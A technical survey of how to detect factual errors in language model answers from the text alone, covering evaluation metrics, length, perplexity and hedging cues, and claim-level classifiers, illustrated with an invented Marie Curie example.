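# Detecting factual errors in language model outputs from the text alone

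## What the detector sees and which errors it has to catch

Large language models answer questions in fluent prose, but some of what they write is false. They get dates wrong, credit people with things they never did, and cite articles that don't exist. The common word for this is hallucination. Checking answers against sources takes time and money, and for some questions no source is available. Many researchers have therefore worked on the harder task of *reference-free* detection, which means judging whether an answer is false without retrieving any documents or having a correct answer to compare it with.

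The *generator* is the language model whose answer is being checked. A *detector* is any procedure that takes all or part of an answer and returns a score for how likely that text is to be false. The detector can be a formula that counts words, a trained classifier or a second language model.

Suppose someone asks a generator when Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and gets this (made up for illustration):

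> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912. Halloran and Wirth describe the award in "Curie's Second Prize", *Journal of Radiochemical History* 14 (1987), pp. 211–229.

All three sentences are worded with equal confidence, but only the first is true. The second is off by a year, since the prize was awarded in 1911, and the article in the third does not exist.

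### Factual errors and unfaithful answers

A *factual error* is a statement that is false about the world. An *unfaithful* statement is one that departs from a document supplied with the question. "Hallucination" ordinarily covers both, but a statement can be unfaithful without being false. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization might mark that as a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on open question answering would call it true. An answer can also be faithful and still wrong, as the Curie answer would have been if the user had pasted in an encyclopedia entry with the misprint "1912".

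Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define faithfulness and factual correctness formally. Let R be the reference answers that come with a test question, and let c be a claim in the model's answer. The answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any c that R does not support. It fails on factual correctness only if it contains a c that either contradicts R or is specific, checkable and untrue. The two tests agree on a bare correct answer, on a wrong answer, and on a correct answer with a false detail added. They disagree when the answer is correct and the added detail is true but missing from R. If R is "1911" and the model writes "1911, eight years after her prize in physics", the faithfulness test counts a hallucination where there is no error. This matters for reference-free detectors even though they never see R, because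 researchers often label the test data by comparing answers with short references.

Definitions also differ on outdated answers. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the training data or the input, and treats factuality as a separate matter that must be judged against an outside authority. By that definition, a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but not hallucinating. This report counts the answer as a factual error because it still misinforms the reader.

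Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, count a statement as a hallucination only if it comes without qualifying language. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, also argue that the word should be reserved for confident mistakes. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it that way. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought the field should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. The broader usage, which includes errors expressed with doubt, is more convenient for building a detector. Under it, "I think it was 1912" is still a factual error, though an easier one to catch, while "I don't know" asserts nothing about the prize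 and so contains no error about it. The narrower term *confident error* means a factual error whose wording, or whose stability when the generator answers again, gives no sign of doubt.

The two errors in the Curie answer are also of different kinds. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, follow earlier work in distinguishing contradiction of a known fact from fabrication. The wrong year contradicts a known fact and can be corrected to the right year, but the article is fabricated and has no true counterpart to replace it.

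### How detection lost its source

Hallucination, in its older sense, meant unfaithfulness to a source. Norman and colleagues trace the term to a 2017 task of turning data into text, and in early machine translation it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Detectors in those settings could compare the output with its source. *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020) introduced the task of finding hallucinated tokens (tokens are the words or word pieces that a model writes one at a time) in text produced from a given input. In *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed detection without a source, arguing that a chatbot or an autocomplete system often has nothing to compare its output with, and that finding a reference may be as hard as writing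 something correct. They kept the token as the unit because a system that spots a false word early might suppress it while still writing. Their dataset, HADES, consists of altered Wikipedia passages. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) objected that altered text may not resemble the mistakes models really make. They instead used passages that the language model GPT-3 had written freely, compared each with further samples from the same model, and called the approach "zero-resource" because it used no external database.

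### What the detector has access to

At a minimum, the detector has a single answer. It may also have the question. If it can put that question to the generator again, it can check whether further answers also say 1912. If the provider shares token probabilities, the detector can tell whether "1912" had a probability of 0.9 or was only slightly more likely than "1911". With full access to the model, it can read the generator's internal states, the arrays of numbers that the network computes while producing each token. Researchers usually call methods that need only text *black-box*, those that use token probabilities *gray-box*, and those that read internal states *white-box*. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering all three, sorts its detectors this way.

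The methods described below use only text. A *single-text detector* uses one answer, with or without its question. A *resampling detector* also samples further answers to the same question.

A detector that sees only the text loses useful evidence, because the generator's own probabilities carry information about its errors and its internal states may carry more. But the user of a commercial model often has no access to either. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI provides no token probabilities for its GPT-5 models, Anthropic has never provided any, and Google provides them for only the 20 most likely candidates at each step. Google now seems to provide even less. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although the older 2.5 Flash had. An auditor with only a saved transcript has even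 less to work with, and cannot resample unless the generator is still running.

A detector that uses a second model to read the passage still works from the text alone, even if it uses that model's probabilities or activations. Manakul and colleagues had the open model LLaMA read GPT-3's passages and used its token probabilities in place of GPT-3's own, which worked noticeably worse. This is not very surprising, because LLaMA's probabilities reflect its own training as well as the passage. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, call such a reader an inspector model and ask researchers to report its use openly, since its signal is not equivalent to the generator's.

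A detector's access to the generator is separate from its access to evidence. Many black-box detectors search the web or a database, so they are not reference-free. The label "reference-free" is also used inconsistently. The method in *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals* (2025) is called "reference-free" because it needs no reference text, but it uses token probabilities and so can't work from the text alone.

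### Answers, sentences and claims

A detector can judge the whole answer, each sentence, or each *claim*, the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. Judged as a whole, the Curie answer is wrong. Two of its three sentences are wrong. One reasonable way to divide it gives five claims: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won the chemistry prize, she won it in 1912, and the cited article exists. The last two are false.

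Another reader might keep "won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912" as a single claim. Two of the four claims would then be false, which raises the share of false claims from 40% to 50% for the same answer. Belikova and Rykov point out that, for claim-level scores generally, the splitting rule is part of the detector, and results obtained under different rules are not interchangeable. They also note that a false claim makes the sentence and the answer containing it false, but a verdict that the answer is false does not show where the error is.

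Whether the detector judges a whole answer or its individual parts hardly matters for short factual replies, but it matters a great deal for a page of biography. Nearly any long answer contains some error, so marking the whole answer as containing one is accurate but useless.

### Four numbers for scoring a detector

Suppose a detector gives the five Curie claims these scores, again invented, with higher meaning more likely false.

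| Claim | In fact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | true | 0.05 |
| She was born in 1867 | true | 0.45 |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | true | 0.10 |
| She won it in 1912 | false | 0.40 |
| The cited article exists | false | 0.80 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item, with ties counting half. Here, two errors and three correct claims make six pairs. The article scores higher than all three correct claims. The wrong year scores higher than two of them but lower than the birth year. The error therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

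AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the items. To act on the scores, someone has to pick a threshold and flag every item that scores above it. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are false, and *recall* is the share of false items that the detector flags. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only the article, so precision is 1 out of 1 and recall is 1 out of 2. At 0.35, it also flags the wrong year and the correct birth year, so recall rises to 2 out of 2 and precision falls to 2 out of 3.

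The fourth number describes the material and not the detector. The *base rate* is the share of checked items that are in fact false, here 2 out of 5. It has a large effect on precision. Take a detector with 80% recall that also flags 10% of true claims by mistake (its *false-positive rate*), and give it 1,000 claims. If 400 are false, it catches 320 and raises 60 false alarms, for a precision of 84%. If only 50 are false, it catches 40 and raises 95 false alarms, and precision drops to 30%. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

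precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

Nothing about the detector changed between the two cases, and its AUROC could be identical in both.

Errors tend to be common in published test sets, which raises detectors' scores. In the GPT-3 passages that Manakul and colleagues labelled, 73% of 1,908 sentences contained something false. They scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores the base rate, here about 73 out of 100. A detector using GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 83, which is a real improvement but much smaller than it would be if chance were 50. Valjakka and colleagues labelled 900 short answers from three small open models and found error rates of 30% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 72% on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts. They do not present these as general error rates, and a much stronger model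 answering everyday questions would presumably err less often. The same detector would then raise more false alarms for each error it caught.

### What can give an error away

With no source to consult, a detector has four kinds of evidence to go on.

The text may contradict itself. One altered passage in HADES describes a cyclist who raced from 1985 to 1987 and "was born in April, 1992", which is impossible whatever the reader knows about cycling. The Curie answer contains no such contradiction. If it had also said that the chemistry prize came eight years after her 1903 physics prize, a detector could have calculated 1911 and noticed the conflict with 1912, but it could not have told which of the dates was wrong.

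An error may show up as something odd in the text's form. Another HADES passage goes from describing a maker of tables and chairs to the *New York Times* ranking him among the year's leading businessmen. The text is grammatical but drifts off the subject. In a citation, the oddity might be a volume number that does not fit the year. The Halloran and Wirth citation has its authors, title, journal, volume and pages all in order, so its form gives a detector little to find.

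The detector may have learned the correct fact in training. A language model whose training data included "1911" many times can recognise 1912 as wrong without looking anything up. This is the only one of the four that bears directly on whether the claim is true, and it is limited to what the detector has learned. People have the same limitation. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues first tried to label text written by GPT-3, their annotators had trouble agreeing unless they could see an original to compare it with. The invented article is harder to catch this way than the date, because a detector that wasn't trained on any mention of it cannot easily distinguish a fictitious article from an obscure one.

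Finally, there may be signs that the generator was guessing. It may hedge, or it may answer differently when asked again, giving 1911, then 1912, then 1910, and naming a new pair of authors for the article each time. Manakul and colleagues explain why one might expect this variation. A model completing "Lionel Messi is a" has seen the answer often and will settle on "footballer", while "John Smith is a" has many continuations of similar probability. But a guess can be right, and a generator can also have learned 1912 from a bad source and repeat it in every sample, so a detector that looks only for disagreement will miss the error.

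## Reading length, fluency and hedging

The detectors that need the least compute look only at the form of an answer. They count its words, measure how predictable the wording is, or search for phrases such as "I think". A program can measure these features, called *surface cues*, without any information about the answer's subject. Surface cues can reveal errors only if language models write differently when they are wrong. They do write somewhat differently, but the difference is smaller than several published scores suggest.

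### Why longer answers contain more errors

A length-based detector counts the words, characters or tokens in an answer and treats a higher count as a higher chance of error. This works partly because longer answers tend to make more claims, any of which could be false. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 50 claims has a 92% chance. Length would therefore predict which answers contain an error even if claims in long answers were no more likely to be false than claims in short ones.

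Individual claims are also slightly less likely to be accurate in longer responses. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from about 100 to 500 words, and checked every claim against Wikipedia and Google Search. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% in the shortest biographies to 90.5% in the longest. For 140 topics other than people, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

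One common explanation is that errors snowball, with each mistake leading to the next. To test this, Zhao and colleagues put a false detail into the first sentence of a biography, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The rest of the text was about as accurate as before (91.2% of claims supported, against 90.8%). Having more preceding text did not reduce accuracy either. Accuracy fell more when the model wrote about one topic than when it moved between several, which suggests that it runs out of the facts it produces most reliably and then turns to less reliable ones.

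Length has only a small effect on the accuracy of single claims, since even in the longest biographies more than nine in ten were correct. It can have a large effect on whether a whole response contains an error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, for one generator on a dataset with responses of very different lengths, 27% of the shortest fifth contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth.

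### When the labels measure length too

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) compared answer length with much more elaborate detectors on short questions. The questions were 3,610 real Google searches from NQ-Open, 3,842 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 4,150 questions from SQuAD. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, were told to answer as briefly as possible. Each model gave one main answer per question, plus ten more samples for the detectors that need them.

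Much of the paper concerns the labels that mark answers as right or wrong. Researchers had often assigned these labels using ROUGE-L, which measures an answer's word overlap with a short reference answer. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, divides its length by the length of each text, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. Researchers usually label an answer a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

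The correct answer "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911" shares one word with the reference "1911". The fractions are 1/9 and 1, so the score is 2/(9 + 1) = 0.2, and the answer is counted as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, so is every correct answer of six words or more. The opposite mistake also occurs. In an example from Janiak and colleagues, "23 episodes" passes easily against the reference "24 episodes" because half the words match.

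A detector that counts words will agree with labels like these because the labels depend heavily on answer length. When Mistral answered without worked examples in its prompt, answer length had an average AUROC of 0.908 under ROUGE labels. Janiak and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini compare each answer with the reference and judge whether the meaning was right. Under those labels, answer length scored 0.644.

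To test which labels to trust, three people judged each of 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and GPT-4o mini disagreed. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. But people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of GPT-4o mini's. (The claim in the paper's discussion that ROUGE has high precision contradicts the paper's table and abstract.) Choosing disputed answers makes the gap look wider than it would in a random sample. But the methods also differed widely across all of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open when the prompt had no worked examples. ROUGE counted 7.8% of them as correct, and GPT-4o mini counted 39.0%.

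The abstract also mentions a performance drop of up to 45.9%. That figure is for perplexity computed from Mistral's own token probabilities, so the detector does not work from text alone. Its AUROC on NQ-Open was 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with GPT-4o mini's. Janiak and colleagues divided the difference by the lower figure; dividing by the higher one would give 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. The detector looked 0.35 better than guessing with ROUGE labels but turned out to be only 0.08 better. The average AUROC of Llama's perplexity hardly changed (0.715 to 0.725).

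### How well length does with better labels

The next table gives AUROC averaged over the three question sets, using GPT-4o mini's labels. Semantic entropy is a resampling detector that groups the ten samples by meaning and measures how scattered they are across the groups.

| Generator and prompt | Length of one answer | Mean length of ten samples | Spread of the ten lengths | Semantic entropy |
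|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, five worked examples | 0.671 | 0.721 | 0.751 | 0.773 |
| Llama, no examples | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.675 | 0.760 |
| Mistral, five worked examples | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.610 | 0.732 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.644 | 0.645 | 0.530 | 0.712 |

Only the length measure in the first column can be used on a single text, and it trails semantic entropy by 0.04 to 0.12. The other two length measures sometimes come closer, but they need ten samples, and anyone who has ten samples can compare their content. Even with the samples, a length measure beat semantic entropy in only one of the twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, and tied in one other. Length did better against other methods. With Mistral and five examples, the length of one answer beat Mistral's perplexity (0.635) and practically matched EigenScore (0.694), which uses the model's internal states.

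Refusals may account for some of this. GPT-4o mini sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and refused, and Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. "I don't have enough information to answer this question" contains no factual error, but it is nine words long where a correct answer might be one, so a detector that counts words is scored as correct for flagging it. With five worked examples, refusals made up about 27% of Llama's supposed hallucinations on both NQ-Open and SQuAD. On TriviaQA, Mistral refused only 11 times, about 1% of its supposed hallucinations.

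Janiak and colleagues did not repeat the test without refusals, but their counts put a limit on how much refusals can matter. AUROC is an average over the items labelled as errors. If refusals make up a share s of those items, then

AUROC(all) = s · AUROC(refusals) + (1 − s) · AUROC(other errors).

In the worst case, every refusal is longer than every correct answer, and AUROC(refusals) is 1. Llama's score of 0.686 for the length of one answer on NQ-Open would then fall to 0.57 for the real errors, which is not much better than guessing. Mistral's score on TriviaQA would fall only from 0.729 to 0.726. So refusals could explain most of the length effect for Llama on two of the question sets, but they explain almost none of it for Mistral on TriviaQA.

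Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found less value in length. They tested four small open models on four question sets, with seven ways of labelling the answers. Length did well under labels based on word overlap, but came last among the methods when a language model labelled the answers by comparing them with the references. People also labelled 450 of the answers, and the language model's labels agreed best with theirs.

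Santilli and colleagues also showed mathematically how labelling mistakes affect a comparison of detectors. Random mistakes move every detector's AUROC toward 0.5, but the better detectors should stay ahead. Mistakes that depend on length favour detectors that depend on length. Santilli and colleagues' less favourable result for length may also come from their prompt, which asked for "a single brief but complete sentence" and so left little room for answers to differ in length. Janiak and colleagues' models could answer in a single word or at length. Neither group tested this explanation.

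### Length across different kinds of question

Length scored much higher in a medical study. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models that read chest X-rays, using 856 images with three prompts each. Across all 15,408 outputs, the number of characters predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782. Outputs with a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters, and clean ones averaged 402. This is indirect evidence for text-only answers, because the errors concern images and omitted findings also counted as hallucinations.

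That figure combines three different tasks. Length scored 0.789 on prompts for a possible diagnosis, 0.645 on prompts for a description of everything visible, and 0.449, slightly worse than guessing, on narrow yes-or-no questions about one finding. The narrow questions produced short answers with relatively few errors, so the combined score is higher partly because length indicates which kind of question the model was answering.

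The 0.789 for diagnoses may have a similar problem. One of the six models, BiomedCLIP, matches images to a fixed list of findings and writes about 128 characters for this prompt, while the others average between 1,399 and 2,752. Wang and Li's published error rates imply that BiomedCLIP wrote about two-thirds of the clean outputs. Length could therefore score well just because it separates BiomedCLIP from the other five models.

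A cutoff such as the 745 characters that worked best in this test is therefore unlikely to work as well for another generator or kind of question. Length is more useful as a baseline. If a detector that needs much more computation can't beat a word count on the same answers, there is little reason to use it.

### Fluency under a second model

*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text token by token and, at each position, gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. For L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L,

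perplexity = exp(−(1/L) · Σ log pᵢ).

Perplexity is lower when text is more predictable, and it would be 2 if every token had a probability of one half. A detector without access to the generator has to compute perplexity with another model, the reader. This approach assumes that the generator produces less probable words when it is guessing, and that the reader also assigns those words low probability.

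A false date can fit its sentence as well as the true one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912" is 12 tokens long, and that the model reading it is unsure of the date, giving the true "1911" a probability of 0.4 and "1912" a probability of 0.3. If the other eleven tokens are unchanged, the false sentence has a perplexity only 2.4% higher than the true one. Replacing "won" with "received" might easily change the perplexity more.

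Now suppose the reader knows the date well, and gives "1911" a probability of 0.9 and "1912" a probability of 0.02. The false sentence then has a perplexity 37% higher than the true one, and a detector that looks for the least likely token has a good chance of finding the year. That success would come from the reader's knowledge of Curie, because the sentence is equally fluent with either year.

In practice, one model's token probabilities have not been good at detecting errors in another model's text. When Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA to score sentences from GPT-3's passages, the average token probability scored 75.4 and the least likely token 74.0, barely above the 73 for guessing. GPT-NeoX and OPT-30B were also close to guessing. Manakul and colleagues suggest this is probably because models have different writing habits, so a model can assign a low probability to an ordinary word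 merely because it would have phrased the sentence differently. For whole passages, the least-likely-token score pointed slightly the wrong way: its correlation with how inaccurate people judged the passage to be was −0.23.

LLaMA did better, at about 81, when they used *entropy*, which measures how widely its predictions are spread at each position:

entropy = −Σ p(w) · log p(w).

The sum covers every word w that could come next, regardless of which one the generator wrote. The entropy at the position of the year is therefore the same whether the generator wrote 1911 or 1912. High entropy marks a place where the writer needed specific knowledge. Errors were common in GPT-3's passages, and such places were often wrong. With a more reliable generator, the same score would presumably flag many correct details.

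Fluency is no more reliable as a sign of accuracy in longer texts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found no correlation between perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and FActScore, which measures the share of a text's claims that a reference source supports, in generated texts on scientific topics. The models were fine-tuned with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. They often wrote more predictable text than a model without that protection, but on average a smaller share of their claims was correct.

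### Hedges and expressions of certainty

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "I think", "perhaps" or "might". A strengthener, such as "I'm certain", does the opposite. A detector can look for both with a list of search patterns. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, built a list of 105 hedges and 76 strengtheners by reading model outputs and revising their patterns until these were right more than 90% of the time.

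Hedges are an imperfect sign of doubt even in human writing. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people also hedge to be polite, and that they hedge more when the consequences are serious. A language model could have learned these habits from human text. A hedge can also be part of the fact being stated, as in "this drug may cause drowsiness", which would be false without the "may".

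With older models, the bigger difficulty was that they rarely hedged. Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models in 2023. Under a plain prompt, no more than 5% of answers contained a hedge or a strengthener. When the prompt asked the models to express their certainty, most answers contained one or the other. Answers with a strengthener were correct 53% of the time and hedged answers 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording was therefore some guide to correctness, although nearly half of the confident answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues attribute the overconfidence partly to training on human preferences, because the people who compared answers tended to prefer those without expressions of uncertainty.

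Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, asked whether hedging at least matches a generator's own uncertainty. A second model rated how decisive each answer sounded, from 0 to 1. The generator then answered the same question 20 more times, and the share of those answers that did not contradict the first served as its confidence. For an answer with one claim,

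faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

If a generator states 1912 without hedging but half of its further answers contradict that, its faithfulness is 1 − |1 − 0.5| = 0.5. Yona and colleagues average faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence, so a generator that never hedges also scores 0.5. With a plain prompt, five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, and none of them hedged. Asking them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, but they still hedged some consistent answers and stated some inconsistent ones without hedging. Even a perfectly faithful generator would not hedge an error that it repeats every time.

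Some newer models hedge without being asked, but their hedging is still a weak sign of error. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing the name it depended on. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Using hedging to detect wrong answers gave an AUROC of 0.56. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

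A detector that flagged every hedged answer would therefore have a recall of about 25% and a false-positive rate of about 11%. In this test, 64% of the hedged answers were wrong, but the models made many mistakes overall. If only 5% of all answers were false, 10% of the flagged answers would be wrong, or nine false alarms for every error caught.

When questions left out a necessary name, the models answered less accurately but hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often (27.3%, against 22.3% for complete questions, a difference that could be chance). The exact numbers call for caution because Sadi and colleagues told the models to be concise and turned reasoning off or as low as possible, which may have affected how much the models hedged. The two raters also disagreed so often about what counted as a hedge that they had to reread the definitions and score that part again.

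A detector that distinguishes strong hedges from weak ones may still misjudge them on new subjects, because the confidence behind a phrase can vary between datasets. For example, it might learn what "perhaps" means from trivia questions and misread it in medical answers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to hedge when uncertain and measured, again by resampling, the average confidence behind each phrase. For GPT-5, that average differed from the confidence behind new uses of the phrase by 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on questions from other datasets.

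Confidence was also rather similar across the phrases. For most models, the order of the phrases by confidence was fairly stable across tasks, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A detector would probably lose little by recording only whether an answer contains a hedge.

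Asking a model to state its confidence as a number instead of a phrase does not necessarily help. In the X-ray test, Qwen2-VL stated 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and nearly three-quarters of those contained a hallucination.

### The three cues on the Curie answer

The perplexity column below describes what one would expect from a typical reader.

| Sentence | In fact | Words | Perplexity under a reader | Hedges |
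|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw in 1867 | true | 8 | low | none |
| Chemistry prize in 1912 | false | 9 | low, unless the reader knows the date | none |
| The Halloran and Wirth article | false | 18 | high | none |

Ranking by length puts the citation first and the wrong year second, which is the correct order, but only by luck. If the generator had written "Marie Curie, the youngest of five children, was born in Warsaw in 1867", that true sentence would have been 13 words long and would have looked more suspicious than the false date. The citation ranks first because citations tend to be long, whether or not they are accurate.

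Perplexity would probably flag the citation too, because the surname Halloran and the page numbers are hard to predict. The same details are hard to predict for most real articles, so a genuine reference to an obscure journal would score about the same. Checking for hedging would flag nothing, because the text contains no hedges.

None of the three cues helps much in detecting the wrong year. If the generator had written 1911 instead, the length and the number of hedges would be the same, and the perplexity would change noticeably only if the reader already knew when Curie won the prize.

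## Training a classifier on single claims

A classifier trained on labelled claims is more likely than any surface cue to detect that 1912 is the wrong year. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until its scores match the labels on many statements marked true or false. The trained classifier takes only the claim as input, so it counts as reference-free even if the people who labelled its training data used an encyclopedia.

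### From an answer to a score

A program, usually a prompted language model, splits the answer into claims. It then rewrites each claim to stand alone, because nobody can judge "She won it in 1912" without knowing who won what. Each claim, once it has a label, becomes one training example, so the Curie answer would supply five.

| In the answer | Rewritten to stand alone | Label |
|---|---|---|
| born in Warsaw | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | true |
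| in 1867 | Marie Curie was born in 1867. | true |
| won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. | true |
| in 1912 | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912. | false |
| the citation | Halloran and Wirth published "Curie's Second Prize" in the *Journal of Radiochemical History* in 1987. | false |

People with access to sources label the claims, or a language model does it in their place. The false examples can be mistakes that generators made on their own, which are slow to collect, or true statements that someone has altered. Altered statements are easier to produce, but they may contain traces of the alteration that reveal the label.

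The simplest classifiers work from word counts. A common weighting called TF-IDF multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by a factor that shrinks as more texts contain the word, so "Warsaw" counts for more than "the". The usual alternative is an encoder, a neural network such as BERT that has already learned from a large body of text to turn a passage into a list of numbers, z. A final layer turns z into a score,

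p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + c))),

where w and c are numbers learned from the labelled claims. With y = 1 for a false claim and y = 0 for a true one, fine-tuning adjusts w, c and the encoder itself to reduce the average of

loss = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)].

If the classifier gives the 1912 claim a score of 0.4, the loss is 0.92. Raising the score to 0.8 cuts the loss to 0.22.

The last step is *calibration*, which aims to make the scores usable as probabilities, so that 80% of the claims with a score of 0.8 really are false. The builder compares scores with labels on claims held back from training, and fits a curve that converts one into the other. The curve suits only material with a similar base rate. If half of the held-back claims were false but only a share b is false in use, Bayes' rule gives

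odds in use = calibrated odds × b / (1 − b),

provided that true claims and false claims each look the same in both settings. With b = 0.05, a score of 0.8 (odds of 4) becomes odds of 0.21, or a probability of 17%.

### What splitting loses

Rewriting can introduce mistakes. Suppose the answer had continued, "Her daughter Irène was also a chemist. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1935." The second sentence is true of Irène Joliot-Curie, but a program that takes "she" to mean Marie turns it into a false claim. A language model might also correct 1912 to 1911 while rewriting, which would hide the error that the classifier should find.

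Splitting can also separate a claim from words that change its meaning. For example, splitting "Marie Curie did not win the prize in 1912, as is sometimes said" could produce the false claim that she won it in 1912, which the original sentence does not assert.

A classifier that sees each claim in isolation cannot detect contradictions between claims. One passage in HADES, a benchmark of altered Wikipedia text, describes a cyclist who raced from 1985 to 1987 and was born in 1992. Either statement is plausible alone. Conflicts with earlier or later text make up two of the six types of hallucination that Liu and colleagues describe in HADES. The classifier can detect some of these conflicts if it reads the whole answer along with the claim.

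### What the classifier can learn

A classifier may score well because it has learned actual facts, the style of the false examples, or the topics on which generators often make errors. A high score is therefore not proof that it can tell true claims from false ones.

Word counts are a poor way to store facts. Victor Grignard really did win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912. A linear classifier adds up one weight for each word, so if four claims pair the two chemists with the two years in otherwise identical wording,

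score(Curie, 1911) + score(Grignard, 1912) = score(Curie, 1912) + score(Grignard, 1911).

The claims on the left are true and those on the right are false. Both sides have the same total score, so the classifier cannot score both false claims above both true ones, however much training data it has. An encoder can respond to a combination of name and year, but only if it has learned the right combination.

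A classifier can score well using only the topic of each claim. In a hypothetical test set, half the claims concern obscure subjects and 60% of those are false, while the other half concern familiar subjects and 10% of those are false. A classifier that gave all the obscure claims one score and all the familiar claims a lower one would have an AUROC of 0.77. This might help someone decide which answers to check first. But two claims that differ only in a date, such as 1911 and 1912, would get the same score, so the classifier could not show which one is wrong.

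Facts stored in the encoder's weights are the most useful of the three. The encoder's pretraining text may have included the fact that Curie won the prize in 1911, and fine-tuning can train the encoder to use that fact when scoring a claim. Which errors the classifier can catch then depends on what the pretraining text covered, so the invented article remains harder to catch than the wrong date.

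### How HADES made and labelled its errors

Liu and colleagues made the errors in HADES by hiding words or names after the first two sentences of each Wikipedia passage and having BERT fill the gaps with different words. They produced 20 altered versions of each passage and kept the most predictable one, as measured by GPT-2, another language model. This removed much of the awkward wording that might have helped a detector based on fluency.

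Four to six people compared each altered span of text with the original and decided whether it was a hallucination. They reached a consensus on 10,954 of 12,719 spans, and 54.5% of those were hallucinations. A detector had to label a highlighted span using either the whole passage or only the text before the span. It had the context that is lost when a passage is split into claims, but it did not have to find the suspicious words.

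The choice of spans limits what we can conclude from a good score. In the first rounds about 90% of the altered spans were hallucinations, so Liu and colleagues discarded many to balance the classes and remove easy cases. These included a large share of the swaps of one date or name for another, which they considered obvious. Such swaps are obvious to someone comparing the text with the original, but a detector has only the altered text, so a change from 1911 to 1912 is one of the hardest errors for it to catch.

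A classifier could also gain some accuracy on the remaining spans just by learning to recognize types of words. About a tenth of these spans were named entities, such as people, places and dates, and over 90% of those were hallucinations, compared with about a third of the verbs.

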